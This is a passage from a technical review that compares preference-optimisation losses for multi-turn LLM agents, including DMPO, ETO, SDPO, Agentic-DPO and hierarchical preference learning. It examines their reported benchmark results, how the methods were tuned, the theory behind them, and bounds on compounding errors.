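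It is also unclear whether either loss helped on the noisy ALFWorld data, because Shi and colleagues give no score there for their fine-tuned agent before preference training. Song and colleagues fine-tuned an agent from the same Llama-2 model, and it scored 0.600 and 0.672, well above the scores for either loss in the noisy setting. Preference training on degenerate losing trajectories may therefore have made the Llama-2 agent worse whichever loss it used, though the two teams trained their agents separately, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

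### Results after filtering

In the clean setting, Shi and colleagues compare DMPO with ETO only for Llama-2, and not on ALFWorld. The last row of the table adds the original ETO results for the same base model.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only, Shi and colleagues | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| ETO, rerun by Shi and colleagues | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
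| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |
| ETO, original results | 0.674 | 0.738 | 0.650 |

DMPO beats the rerun of ETO by 0.039 on seen ScienceWorld tasks and by 0.003 and 0.006 on the other two test sets. Only the 0.039 lead is large compared with the spread over seeds, which is at most 0.005 in this table. Most of the improvement over fine-tuning comes from preference training itself. On WebShop, for example, ETO improves on fine-tuning by 0.067 and DMPO by 0.070.

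The original ETO agent scored higher than DMPO on both ScienceWorld tests but lower on WebShop. This doesn't show that ETO is better, because the two teams' fine-tuned agents already differed by 0.106 on seen ScienceWorld tasks before preference training. Scores for the two teams' implementations of ETO differed by 0.024 to 0.053, while changing the loss within one implementation changed scores by at most 0.039. The details of fine-tuning and data collection can therefore matter as much as the choice between these losses.

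The quality of the losing trajectories also seems to matter more than the choice of loss. The plain loss on filtered data beat DMPO on degenerate data in all three tests, with 0.698 against 0.666 in WebShop, 0.685 against 0.619 on seen ScienceWorld tasks and 0.611 against 0.584 on unseen ones. A developer who can detect repeated actions automatically would therefore probably gain more from removing the trajectories that contain them than from adopting DMPO.

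Both this comparison and the one between ETO and DMPO are uncertain because Shi and colleagues don't say how many rounds of exploration the DMPO agent had. They describe ETO as a method that explores repeatedly to improve its preference data. If the number of rounds differed, so did the data, and the table does not isolate the effect of the loss.

In an appendix, they also compared the trained agents on MT-Bench, a test of general chat with two-turn questions. Most comparisons ended in a tie, but the DMPO agents won more often than they lost, whichever environment they had trained on. The widest gap was 23.8% wins to 6.2% losses, on second-turn questions after training on ALFWorld. This suggests that DMPO does less damage to a model's general abilities, perhaps simply because its smaller weights change the model less.

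### Early turns or length?

Shi and colleagues attribute the results on noisy data to DMPO's emphasis on early turns. They argue that expert actions at the start of a trajectory are reliable, while rejected trajectories contain more noise later on. They tested this by varying γ in WebShop. Both base models did best with a small γ when the rejected trajectories were noisy and with a large γ when they were clean.

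This pattern fits their explanation, because with a small γ the loss barely depends on what the agent did after its first action. Ignoring those later steps should help when most of them are nonsense, but it wastes data when they contain informative mistakes.

But the theory behind DMPO isn't needed to explain this pattern. Any weights that fall quickly from turn to turn would protect the agent from noise in late turns, and so would cutting each rejected trajectory where it starts to repeat itself. The experiment also shows that the best value of γ depends on the quality of the data, so DMPO has no safe default for it.

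Another experiment, with Mistral on ScienceWorld, tested the effect of length by dividing the noisy rejected trajectories into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each. Performance with plain DPO fell rapidly as the rejected trajectories got longer, while performance with DMPO held up. This is the most direct evidence that DMPO handles long rejected trajectories better, which is relevant to developers whose agents often get stuck and run to the step limit.

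Shi and colleagues attribute this result to the length normalisation, but the discount could also produce it. With γ = 0.5, the normalising factor (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ) is nearly the same for five turns (0.516) as for twenty (0.500), and a trajectory's total weight hardly depends on its length because later turns get almost no weight. With γ = 0.9, the factor varies more, from 0.244 to 0.114, but long trajectories still have more total weight than short ones. Shi and colleagues don't state which γ they used in this experiment.

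Length and quality also changed together. A long degenerate trajectory probably repeats the same useless action many times. Making that repetition less likely can be enough to greatly reduce the summed loss on a pair containing such a trajectory, and once the margin is wide, the pair hardly trains the agent's other decisions. A long but sensible failure might not have this effect.

Researchers would need at least two more versions of the loss to separate the explanations. One would weight the turns by γᵗ without DMPO's length factor, and the other would weight all turns equally but normalise by length. Testing both on long losing trajectories, with and without repetition, would show whether early weighting, normalisation or protection from nonsense accounts for the result.

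The paper's worked example adds little support for the early-turn explanation. Both agents had to buy green modern velvet dining chairs for less than 200 dollars. The DPO agent scored 0.33 and the DMPO agent 1.0. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the first step, where only the DMPO agent mentioned the price. But both agents sent the shop the same search query, and the DPO agent considered the price in its next thought. The DMPO agent also bought chairs that it had described as slightly over budget.

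### Was the comparison equally tuned?

DMPO has one more parameter to tune than the plain loss. Shi and colleagues tried nine values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 and ten values of γ from 0.1 to 0.99, which allows 90 combinations. They don't describe tuning the plain loss. Song and colleagues used β = 0.1 in WebShop and ScienceWorld and 0.5 in ALFWorld, but those values may not suit agents trained on degenerate losing trajectories.

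β affects how strongly the loss reacts to long trajectories. If a rejected 20-turn trajectory produces a very large summed log-ratio, a different β might recover some of the lost performance. Values of β aren't comparable between the two losses, so β needs to be tuned separately for each.

The paper also doesn't explain how its authors chose the final values. It lists training and test tasks but mentions no separate validation set. If they chose γ by its test score, DMPO would have an advantage even if γ made no real difference. For example, if ten values of γ were equally good and their measured scores varied around the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the ten would on average score 0.015 above that mean. That margin is larger than five of DMPO's eight leads in the noisy setting. Searching over β as well could increase the advantage. This doesn't show that they tuned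 on the test set, but small leads are hard to interpret without a description of the tuning.

### Tests by other researchers

Ma and colleagues had no obvious stake in whether ETO or DMPO did better, because both were baselines for their own method, SDPO. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues generated by GPT-4-turbo. For each dialogue in which the agent scored below 7 out of 10 on its social goal, they sampled five new dialogues from the beginning to find a better one. They then used the same preference pairs to train the model separately with ETO and DMPO.

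The table shows their results on SOTOPIA, where the agent talked to a copy of itself, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. Each cell gives the agent's goal score (0 to 10), then the relationship score (−5 to 5).

| Training | With itself | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 7.81 / 3.05 | 7.53 / 2.78 | 7.18 / 2.59 | 5.16 |
| ETO | 8.29 / 3.39 | 8.02 / 3.03 | 7.38 / 2.56 | 5.45 |
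| DMPO | 8.28 / 3.37 | 8.00 / 2.98 | 7.41 / 2.54 | 5.43 |

ETO is ahead on five of the six scores, but never by more than 0.05. With Mistral as the base model, DMPO leads by 0.04 and 0.03 on the two goal scores, trails by 0.01 on one relationship score and ties on the other. The average on the harder SOTOPIA tasks was 4.20 for ETO and 4.11 for DMPO. On those tasks, DMPO's goal score was higher than ETO's when the agent talked to itself (6.67 against 6.40) and lower when it talked to GPT-4o (5.90 against 6.47). This looks more like noise than a consistent difference between the losses.

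Only the loss changes in this comparison, so it tests DMPO more directly than the DMPO paper's comparison with ETO. But Ma and colleagues ran each test once, saying the results are numerically stable, and they don't report the value of γ or how they tuned the baselines. If their code uses the shortened formula for φ printed in their paper, they tested a loss with flatter weights than the real DMPO loss, which would make similar scores more likely.

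The results may also differ because of the data. The rejected dialogues in SOTOPIA are failed negotiations and other conversations, which presumably contain few of the meaningless loops that Shi and colleagues found. They also can't grow as long as a stuck agent's trajectory in ScienceWorld, because the 20-turn limit covers both speakers. If DMPO mainly helps when rejected trajectories are long and degenerate, it should have little effect on SOTOPIA.

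Jung and colleagues' experiment with a tool-calling assistant suggests the same, since the shortened DMPO weights alone did no better than the plain sum.

*PGPO* (2025) and *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) use ETO, which trains with trajectory-level DPO, as a baseline but do not test DMPO. One set of ETO scores in *PGPO* matches those of Song and colleagues to the last digit on WebShop and both ALFWorld tests, so it was probably copied rather than rerun.

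*LiteCoder-Terminal* applies DMPO to a fine-tuned agent with 4 billion parameters that works in a command line. The researchers sampled two attempts in each of 602 environments and kept the pairs in which one attempt passed more of the automatic checks. Both trajectories in a pair came from the agent itself, whereas Shi and colleagues used an expert's trajectory as the winner. The share of tasks solved rose from 4.78% to 6.10% on Terminal Bench 2.0 and from 21.5% to 23.0% on Terminal Bench Pro, but fell from 14.69% to 14.38% on Terminal Bench 1.0. The gain on version 2.0 is smaller than the spread of 1.83 points reported for the fine-tuned agent over four runs. The researchers didn't run the plain loss on the same pairs, so we can't tell whether DMPO's weights made a difference.

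## Is it better to compare parts of trajectories?

Agents trained on parts of trajectories have usually done better than agents trained on whole ones, but the finest comparison isn't always the best. The clearest gains came from cutting turns that had little to do with the outcome. In one set of experiments, labelling every step took about 25 times as many model calls as labelling whole trajectories and brought almost no improvement. Comparing parts also complicates the theory, because a segment that stops before the end of the episode leaves a soft value in the loss, even if both segments have the same number of turns.

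### Sound turns in a losing trajectory

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the record of a household agent that had to put a cool mug in a cabinet. The agent searched the kitchen, found a mug, picked it up and put it in a cabinet without cooling it. It then treated the task as finished, spent its remaining turns on actions that had no effect, such as "prepare for next task", and received no reward.

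If a developer paired this record with a successful one, trajectory-level DPO would push down the probability of every turn in it with the same weight, including the correct turns of finding the mug and picking it up. The decisive error was the single choice to walk to the cabinet instead of the fridge.

With unlimited data this problem would disappear, because the optimal log-ratios give each turn its own credit. Successful agents also pick up the mug, so their trajectories would raise the probability of that action again. But a state contains the full history, and the same history rarely occurs twice. The model has to generalise from similar histories, and a few thousand pairs may not be enough for that.

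Ma and colleagues point out another problem in dialogues. If the agent restarts the conversation, the other speaker may also behave differently. The new conversation may then score higher because that speaker was more accommodating, and the agent learns to repeat whatever it happened to say.

### Cutting out a segment

SDPO (Segment-Level Direct Preference Optimization), the method of Ma and colleagues, starts from the same low-scoring conversations that served as the losing conversations for ETO and DMPO. In each one, GPT-4o identifies a turn that mattered for the goal and could have gone better. The agent then resumes the conversation five times from just before that turn. If the best of the five improves on the original's goal or relationship score, it becomes the winning conversation. Otherwise the developers discard the example.

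GPT-4o next selects the segment of the winning conversation that earned the higher score. The developers take a segment of the same length from the losing conversation, and both segments start at the first turn on which the two conversations differ. If that is turn e and each segment has k turns, the loss is

L = −log σ( β Σₜ ρ(sₜ⁺, aₜ⁺) − β Σₜ ρ(sₜ⁻, aₜ⁻) ),  with t from e to e + k − 1 in both sums

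This loss is trajectory-level DPO without the turns before and after the segments. Both conversations share the earlier turns, so they would cancel, and the loss differs from trajectory-level DPO only in ignoring the turns after the segments. This omits at least two turns from about 83% of the 1,019 pairs.

On SOTOPIA, the benchmark of social conversations, Llama-3.1-8B's average of the goal and relationship scores was 5.16 after fine-tuning, and SDPO raised it to 5.63. DPO on the single differing turn reached 5.34, while ETO and DMPO, which compare whole conversations, reached 5.45 and 5.43. Imitating only the winning conversations gave 5.17, so the improvement depended on comparing them with losing ones. SDPO also had the highest scores among the trained versions of Mistral.

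These results come from one test run per agent. GPT-4o located the errors, chose the segments and judged the final conversations, so SDPO's training pairs contain more information about the judge's preferences than ETO's do. Agents trained with preference losses also talked more than the fine-tuned one, but SDPO still outperformed the other multi-turn methods when Ma and colleagues stopped its conversations after ten of the agent's turns.

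### How long should a segment be?

Ma and colleagues varied the segment lengths, and the next table shows the results. Each cell gives the goal score, then the relationship score.

| Losing segment | Winning segment | With itself | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 1 turn | 7.95 / 3.28 | 7.80 / 2.97 |
| 3 turns | 3 turns | 8.40 / 3.64 | 8.10 / 3.13 |
| 5 turns | 5 turns | 8.34 / 3.60 | 8.09 / 3.11 |
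| Same as winner | Chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 / 3.69 | 8.13 / 3.16 |
| 1 turn | 3 turns | 7.77 / 3.08 | 7.68 / 2.81 |
| 3 turns | 5 turns | 8.07 / 3.16 | 7.91 / 2.92 |
| 3 turns | 1 turn | collapsed | collapsed |
| 5 turns | 3 turns | collapsed | collapsed |
| All from the error on | All from the error on | 8.19 / 3.34 | 7.97 / 3.01 |

Ma and colleagues list only odd segment lengths, which suggests that they count the other speaker's turns as well as the agent's. A segment of three would then contain two of the agent's turns and the reply between them.

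Three-turn segments clearly did better than one-turn segments. They beat five-turn segments by at most 0.06, which is too small to mean much in a single run. Letting GPT-4o choose the segment length raised the goal score in self-chat by another 0.16, but it chose three turns for 89% of the pairs, so this gain would have to come from the other 11%.

The agents in the last row learned from conversations that were resumed at the faulty turn but not cut at the end. They did slightly worse than ordinary ETO, which samples whole conversations from the beginning and scored 8.29 and 3.39 in self-chat. Resuming at the error therefore brought no gain by itself, and the improvement appeared only when the segments were also cut. Cutting both removes irrelevant turns and makes the lengths equal, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

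Training collapsed in two settings, leaving agents that could no longer hold a normal conversation. In both, the losing segment was longer than the winning one. Ma and colleagues see the results for unequal segments as support for their theory, in which the partition function cancels only when the segments are equal in length. But a leftover constant would shift the margin by the same amount in either direction, and the agents did not collapse when the winning segment was longer.

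Unequal segment lengths are a simpler explanation and fit the pattern better. If the losing segment has three turns and the winning segment has one, lowering the log-ratio of every turn by the same amount increases the margin by twice that amount. The model can therefore reduce the loss by making every turn less probable, and it can keep doing so because a log-probability has no lower limit. When the winning segment is longer, the model can reduce the loss by making every turn more probable, but only until the probabilities reach one. When the segments have the same number of turns, changing every log-ratio by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged.

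The source of the winning conversations also mattered. When GPT-4-turbo continued the conversations in the agent's place, its continuations scored higher than the agent's own, but the agent trained on them did worse, with a goal score of 8.11 in self-chat compared with 8.42. Ma and colleagues noticed that the model assigned much lower probability to GPT-4-turbo's segments than to the losing ones, which may explain the difference.

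### How rigorous is the segment loss?

The equal weights in Ma and colleagues' loss don't follow from their derivation, although they present the loss as a rigorous result. Deriving the loss from DMPO's occupancy measure would count early turns more often than late ones, whereas M-DPO's constant penalty gives every turn the same weight.

Their printed formula for the occupancy measure also stops one action too early. Taken literally, it would weight each turn by the number of turns after it in the segment, so a segment of three turns would have weights of 2, 1 and 0. A segment of one turn would have no loss, although it should give ordinary DPO.

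M-DPO's derivation also shows what the equal length doesn't fix. With deterministic replies and a reward only at the end of the episode, the log-ratios of a segment that stops early add up to

β Σₜ ρ(sₜ, aₜ) = V(s_end) − V(sₑ)

where s_end is the state in which the segment stops. Both segments start in the same state, so V(sₑ) cancels. V(s_end) doesn't, since the two segments stop in different states. The loss therefore fits a comparison of the agent's prospects at the two cuts, while the label says which conversation had the better score in the end.

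In the stop-or-go example with β = 1, suppose a developer cuts every trajectory after its first turn, so that "go" and "stop" have the same length. The optimal log-ratios differ by 0.620, the soft value of the state after "go", and the optimum is to choose "go" 65.0% of the time. But if the agent chooses at random between the rewards of 1 and 0 after "go", then "go" wins 61.6% of the comparisons with "stop" under the Bradley-Terry model, and the loss trains the agent to choose "go" at that rate. Because the loss ignores the agent's second choice, that choice adds randomness to the comparisons, much like a random reply.

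The bias is small here, and it disappears if both segments run to the end of the episode, because no future value remains. It also disappears if the outcome is already settled at the cut and only goodbyes follow, because the soft value then equals the final score. GPT-4o's choice of segment is meant to achieve this for the winning conversation. A developer could also remove the bias by labeling the segments according to how well placed the agent is at the cut, which is what the log-ratios represent. If rewards arrive during the segments, the bias disappears as long as the two end states have equal prospects.

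SDPO's weak point is its treatment of the losing conversation, which it cuts to the length of the winning segment whether or not the outcome is settled by then. The agent may still have had a good chance of success at that point and made its worst mistake later. Ma and colleagues concede that a losing segment may miss some errors or include turns without errors, and they know of no theory that justifies segments of unequal length. M-DPO's derivation does justify unequal lengths when both trajectories run to the end.

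### Comparing single actions

Chen and Yuille avoid the problem of where to cut a trajectory by comparing single actions. In their method, Agentic-DPO, the model being trained proposes four actions at each state of an expert's trajectory. Chen and Yuille remove those that they can't parse or that are equivalent to the expert's action, for example because they call the same tool with the same arguments. The most probable remaining action becomes the rejected one, and the expert's action is the preferred one. Training doesn't execute the rejected action, so it needs no contact with the environment.

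Both actions follow the same history, so the partition function cancels exactly, as it does in DPO. At the optimum, the scaled log-ratios differ by Q(s, a⁺) − Q(s, a⁻), where Q averages over the possible replies from the environment or the user. The comparison therefore remains valid when replies are random, whereas M-DPO's loss is biased in that case.

The accuracy of comparing parts of trajectories depends on the labels. Chen and Yuille treat the expert's action as better without checking what the model's action would have led to. If the expert looks for a mug in the sink and the model would have looked on the shelf, the loss makes the model less likely to search the shelf, even though that is a sensible place to look. Removing only equivalent actions doesn't prevent this.

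Long actions could still dominate short ones, as they do in the ordinary summed loss. Chen and Yuille therefore replace β by

β′ = β / √max(n⁺, n⁻)

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of tokens in the two actions. Unlike averaging, this divides both sides by the same number, so the partition function still cancels. The strength of the KL penalty now varies from pair to pair, however, and the loss no longer belongs to a single objective with one β. With their setting of β = 0.008, a pair whose longer action has 100 tokens gets β′ = 0.0008.

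The full loss also contains an imitation term for the expert's action, with a weight of 0.5. On a test of tool calls, removing this term lowered the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model from 90.9% to 72.5%. Xiong and colleagues found that a similar term hurt their mathematics agents. The data may explain the difference, because their winning trajectories came from the model itself, while an expert's actions may be improbable for the model from the start. Skipping the initial fine-tuning reduced accuracy to zero because the model then wrote tool calls that the test couldn't parse.

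Chen and Yuille also show the model the same decisions in several formats, for instance with renamed tools, so that it doesn't learn to prefer a style of writing. The table gives the percentages for their 9-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds. StableToolBench tests tool calls, and its perturbed version changes details such as tool names. In τ-bench retail, the agent serves a simulated shop customer, and in Mind2Web it chooses steps on recorded websites. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several fresh attempts at each task.

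| Training | StableToolBench | Perturbed | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 78.5 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on several formats | 92.2 | 90.1 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| ETO | 92.5 | 91.1 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 88.6 | 84.9 | 40.0 | not run |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 92.0 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

Agentic-DPO has the highest score in every column and also led with models of 2 and 4 billion parameters. But on the tool-call tests, most of its improvement over plain fine-tuning comes from the additional formats. Without these formats, Agentic-DPO with the 2-billion-parameter model scored 88.0% on the standard test and 76.6% on the perturbed one, while ETO scored 85.3% and 81.3%. Comparing single actions doesn't by itself make an agent more robust to unfamiliar formats.

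The customer-service results are more favourable to comparing single actions. ETO's score varied by 11.8 points between seeds, which Chen and Yuille attribute to the high variance of learning from whole trajectories. With the two smaller models, ETO was stable and Agentic-DPO led it by 6 to 7 points. The gap between Agentic-DPO and GRPO is within the spread between seeds, but compared with a fine-tuning step, a training step took 1.6 times as long with Agentic-DPO and 13.6 times as long with GRPO.

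### Matching turns from different trajectories

Researchers can also take labels from whole trajectories and then pair up individual turns. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* describes such a method, Φ-MPO, for agents that answer questions with search and code tools. "Fairness" in the paper's subtitle means keeping common kinds of reasoning from crowding rare ones out of training.

For each question, the agent makes four attempts. A correct answer earns 1, and the researchers subtract up to 0.05 for tool calls and up to 0.05 for length. The highest-scoring attempt becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. As described, this rule also produces a pair when all four attempts fail, and the loss then favours the failure with the fewest tool calls and turns.

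The researchers next match each turn of the winner with a similar turn of the loser, without going backwards in either trajectory. Two turns count as similar if they share an action, a tool and much of the text in the agent's memory. For a matched pair of turns i and j, the predicted chance of the right preference is

pᵢⱼ = σ( β ρ(sᵢ⁺, aᵢ⁺) − β ρ(sⱼ⁻, aⱼ⁻) )

and the loss is the average of −(1 − pᵢⱼ)ᶠ log pᵢⱼ over all matched pairs. The exponent f reduces the influence of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. With f = 2, the factor is 0.25 for a pair with p = 0.5 and only 0.01 for one with p = 0.9. The researchers add this loss to trajectory-level DPO, to which they apply the same factor.

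Matching could help with credit assignment. If both attempts made the same search in nearly the same situation, the two log-ratios almost cancel, and the loss mostly affects the turns on which the attempts differ. But every matched turn still gets its label from the final outcome. A turn that tries to correct an earlier mistake in the losing attempt may be the right action, but the loss still pushes its probability down.

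The states of matched turns also differ, so their partition functions don't cancel. At the optimum, the difference between the scaled log-ratios is

[ Q(sᵢ⁺, aᵢ⁺) − V(sᵢ⁺) ] − [ Q(sⱼ⁻, aⱼ⁻) − V(sⱼ⁻) ]

Each bracket measures how much an action improves the agent's existing prospects. Suppose the winner has found the answer and only needs to write it down, while the loser is stuck and runs a useful new search. The winner's action hardly changes its prospects, and the loser's action improves them a lot. The correct difference is then negative, but the label implies that it is positive. Such mismatches are less likely, but still possible, when the memories are similar.

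The experiments nevertheless show large gains. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of search questions, on general assistant tasks (GAIA), and on competition mathematics (AIME24).

| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained planner | 58.4 | 60.0 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| With matched turns | 76.0 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |
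| With matched turns and f = 2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

Matching turns added 13 to 15 points on all four tests, which is unlikely to be noise. The exponent added another 5 to 7 points, but *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* doesn't report how much the scores vary between seeds, and f = 2 was the best of five values tried on these same tests. With f = 5, the scores were no higher than without the exponent. The paper also lacks a control that pairs turns at random, which would show whether the similarity of the states matters or whether any additional loss on individual turns would have helped.

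Some environments score every turn, which lets developers rank turns within a single trajectory. *POLO* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to improve a drug molecule over about five turns, and a program scores each new version. It adds a pairwise loss to a reinforcement learning objective. The loss compares turns from the same trajectory and treats the better-scoring turn as the winner. Five turns give up to ten comparisons without further scoring, but these add no information beyond the five scores. The two turns in a pair again follow different histories, so the partition function remains here too. The trained system succeeded on 84% of tasks with one target property, but it also used an evolutionary search and prior training on 500,000 molecular modifications, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the pairwise loss.

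### Mixing whole trajectories, groups and steps

The loss in Gao and colleagues' hierarchical preference learning (HPL) is the sum of an imitation term, trajectory-level DPO, a step-level loss and a loss for groups of actions. The step-level loss comes from an earlier method, IPR. The fine-tuned agent continues from each state of the expert's trajectory to the end, and the loss compares its turns with the expert's remaining turns. Both sequences run to the end, so M-DPO's derivation applies from that state on.

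A group is a short run of actions, ideally one that completes a subtask such as fetching an apple from the fridge. Gao and colleagues tried four ways of dividing trajectories into groups: into three equal parts, into runs of three actions, at points where the agent was unsure what to do, and into subtasks named by GPT-4o. For each group, the fine-tuned agent produces a losing group of the same length from the same history. The agent then continues to the end five times from the state after each group, and the group's score is the average result. Training begins with pairs of short groups whose scores differ widely, and later adds longer groups and pairs with closer scores.

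Like an SDPO segment, a group stops before the end of the episode. Gao and colleagues derive the resulting bias in an appendix and give a bound that shrinks with γᵏ, where k is the length of the group. The bound is of little use for their tasks, which reward only the outcome and are modeled with γ close to 1. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and their β of 0.3, groups would need 637 turns to keep the bias below 0.1 by their formula, but an ALFWorld episode in their experiments has at most 30 turns.

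Their data suit the loss better than this proof suggests. A group's score estimates how well the agent would do from the point where the group stops, which is roughly what the truncated log-ratios represent. This estimate is the fine-tuned agent's average result rather than the soft value, but it is much closer to the right quantity than the final score of one conversation.

The next table shows the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The averages also include WebShop and a benchmark of database queries. The call counts are for generating the ALFWorld data, and for HPL they cover only the groups.

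| Training | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | Average | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 61.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 | none |
| ETO | 65.5 | 66.4 | 55.4 | 30,000 |
| IPR | 65.2 | 66.7 | 55.5 | 750,000 |
| HPL, three equal parts | 69.5 | 74.4 | 58.5 | 207,000 |
| HPL, runs of three actions | 70.5 | 66.4 | 56.7 | 213,000 |
| HPL, subtasks named by GPT-4o | 72.9 | 74.1 | 59.4 | 221,000 |

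IPR's step-level labels needed 25 times as many calls as ETO's trajectory labels, but the two methods performed about equally well. On a model with 7 billion parameters, IPR averaged 63.8 and ETO 63.5, compared with 67.3 for the best version of HPL. Most of HPL's advantage comes from ALFWorld. On WebShop, its average reward with the larger model was only about one point higher than IPR's and ETO's.

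Gao and colleagues found that removing the group loss hurt HPL more than removing either of the other two losses. Mixing all groups from the beginning lowered the larger model's average from 67.8 to 65.3, so a good part of HPL's lead over ETO and IPR depends on the order of training. For the smaller model, dividing trajectories into three equal parts worked almost as well as using GPT-4o's subtasks, but for the larger one it was two points worse.

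HPL also needs more calls than the table shows, because its loss includes the trajectory and step comparisons. A developer who generates all the data needs about a million calls, a third more than for IPR alone. Leaving out the step comparison would reduce this to about a quarter of that number. Gao and colleagues tested that version on the larger model, and it did better than the version without groups.

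### What finer labels cost

A label for a whole trajectory is the easiest to collect, because the environment supplies it after one attempt. It records the outcome accurately but doesn't show which turn was responsible. Rollouts from intermediate states provide that information, but with sampling noise. If the agent succeeds half the time from some state, the average of five rollouts has a standard error of 0.22, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.32. A measured difference of 0.4 between two groups could therefore easily be chance. Dividing the same number of rollouts among fewer, longer groups gives each group more rollouts, which is part of Gao and colleagues' argument for groups.

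SDPO replaces most of these rollouts with the judgement of GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues list 1,202 located errors, so they needed about 6,000 new continuations to obtain their 1,019 pairs. Three of them checked 40 pairs by hand. On average, they judged the location of the error correct in 27.3 pairs, ambiguous in 10.7 and wrong in 2.0. They judged the chosen segment correct in 25.0 pairs, ambiguous in 13.3 and wrong in 1.7. In the ambiguous cases, GPT-4o's choice was usually reasonable, but the checkers couldn't tell whether it was the best one.

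Agentic-DPO needs only a few sampled actions per state, without rollouts or a judge. Sampling more than two to four actions brought little further gain, and collecting the rejected actions once was enough for the largest model. Of the ways to get a label for every turn, it therefore takes the least work, provided that the developer has expert trajectories and that departures from them are usually mistakes.

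## Do these losses stop errors from compounding?

No weighting of the log-ratios can by itself stop errors from compounding. Early mistakes are most harmful when they lead an agent into states where its training data don't show what to do, and only new data can fix that. Shi and colleagues claim that DMPO's penalty steers an agent back to the expert's path, but that doesn't hold when the state is the full history. REFUEL addresses the problem more directly by collecting new data from the current model before each update, and it did well in simulated dialogues of five turns.

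### How fast can errors add up?

Suppose an agent imitates an expert. In the states that the expert visits, it deviates from the expert's action in a fraction ε of turns, and each turn costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on the agent's extra cost grows with the square of the number of turns. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write it as

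cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The square comes from the worst case, in which the agent makes mistakes only on its first turn. If its error rate averages ε over T turns, it gets the first turn wrong with probability Tε. If a wrong first turn ruins the whole episode, at a cost of T, the expected cost is T²ε. Spreading the mistakes evenly over the turns roughly halves this figure. The table gives the extra cost for ε = 0.01.

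| Case | 10 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Each mistake costs one turn (Tε) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Evenly spread mistakes, and the first ruins all turns from then on | 0.53 | 10.9 |
| Upper bound (T²ε) | 1 | 25 |
| Largest possible cost (T) | 10 | 50 |

With this error rate, the bound exceeds the largest possible cost in episodes of more than 100 turns, where it no longer says anything.

For most agent tasks, the bound stops being useful much sooner. A shopping agent earns at most 1 for the whole episode, so it can't lose more than 1. The bound already reaches this limit at 10 turns, and at 50 turns it is 25 times too large. A better bound for such tasks comes from the chance of making any mistake within T turns, which is at most Tε because the agent stays in states that the expert visits until its first mistake. Its expected loss is therefore at most 0.1 over 10 turns and 0.5 over 50. When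 only the outcome counts, the expected loss grows at most linearly even under pure imitation, but the agent can still lose the entire reward through a single mistake.

Ross and colleagues prove a second bound for an agent whose error rate is ε in the states that it reaches itself:

cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the expert + cTε

Here c is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can repair most mistakes, c is small. Suppose no single mistake in the shop lowers the expert's expected score by more than 0.2. An agent with an error rate of 0.01 in the states it visits then loses at most 0.1 over 50 turns, compared with 0.5 under the previous bound. If mistakes can't be repaired, c can grow with T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

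The two bounds use different error rates. ε is probably higher in the agent's own states, which include the confusing ones that follow its mistakes. Ross and colleagues lower it with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The current model acts, the expert labels each state it reaches with the right action, and the developers retrain the model on all the labels so far. After enough rounds, at least one of the models has an error rate in its own states that is nearly as low as the best any single policy could have achieved on all the collected data.

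### What do preference pairs teach about recovery?

Preference pairs contain some of the agent's own states, but often without the expert actions that DAgger would supply for them. When a pair ranks an expert trajectory above the agent's own attempt, as in ETO and DMPO, the agent's states after the two diverge appear only with actions that the loss makes less probable, and the loss doesn't specify which actions should replace them.

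After the household agent put an uncooled mug in the cabinet, for example, its later actions were useless, and trajectory-level DPO would make them less likely. But in the winning trajectory the expert cools the mug first, so the agent gets no example of taking a warm mug back out of the cabinet and carrying it to the fridge, and has to generalise from other tasks. Agentic-DPO gives even less information about recovery, because it compares actions only in states that the expert visited.

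Pairs can be more informative when the agent produced both trajectories. In Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a winning attempt could include a program that crashed and the model's successful fix. Training then makes the fix more likely in the kind of state that the model's own mistakes lead to. How often winning attempts include such fixes depends on how often the model already recovers from its mistakes.

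A preference loss can also improve an agent without changing how its errors compound. If it halves the error rate in the expert's states, the agent succeeds more often because it goes wrong less often. Shi and colleagues infer from DMPO's higher rewards that it reduces compounding errors, but those rewards could come from fewer first mistakes or from better recovery. When they reran ETO, which has no occupancy penalty, it improved on fine-tuning in WebShop by almost as much as DMPO did.

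### Can an occupancy penalty lead an agent back?

Shi and colleagues illustrate their claim with an agent that has strayed into a state absent from the expert's data. They argue that a penalty on the policy leaves the agent acting at random there and drifting further away, whereas a penalty on the occupancy measure leads it to prefer actions that return it to the expert's path, because these make its visits resemble the expert's again.

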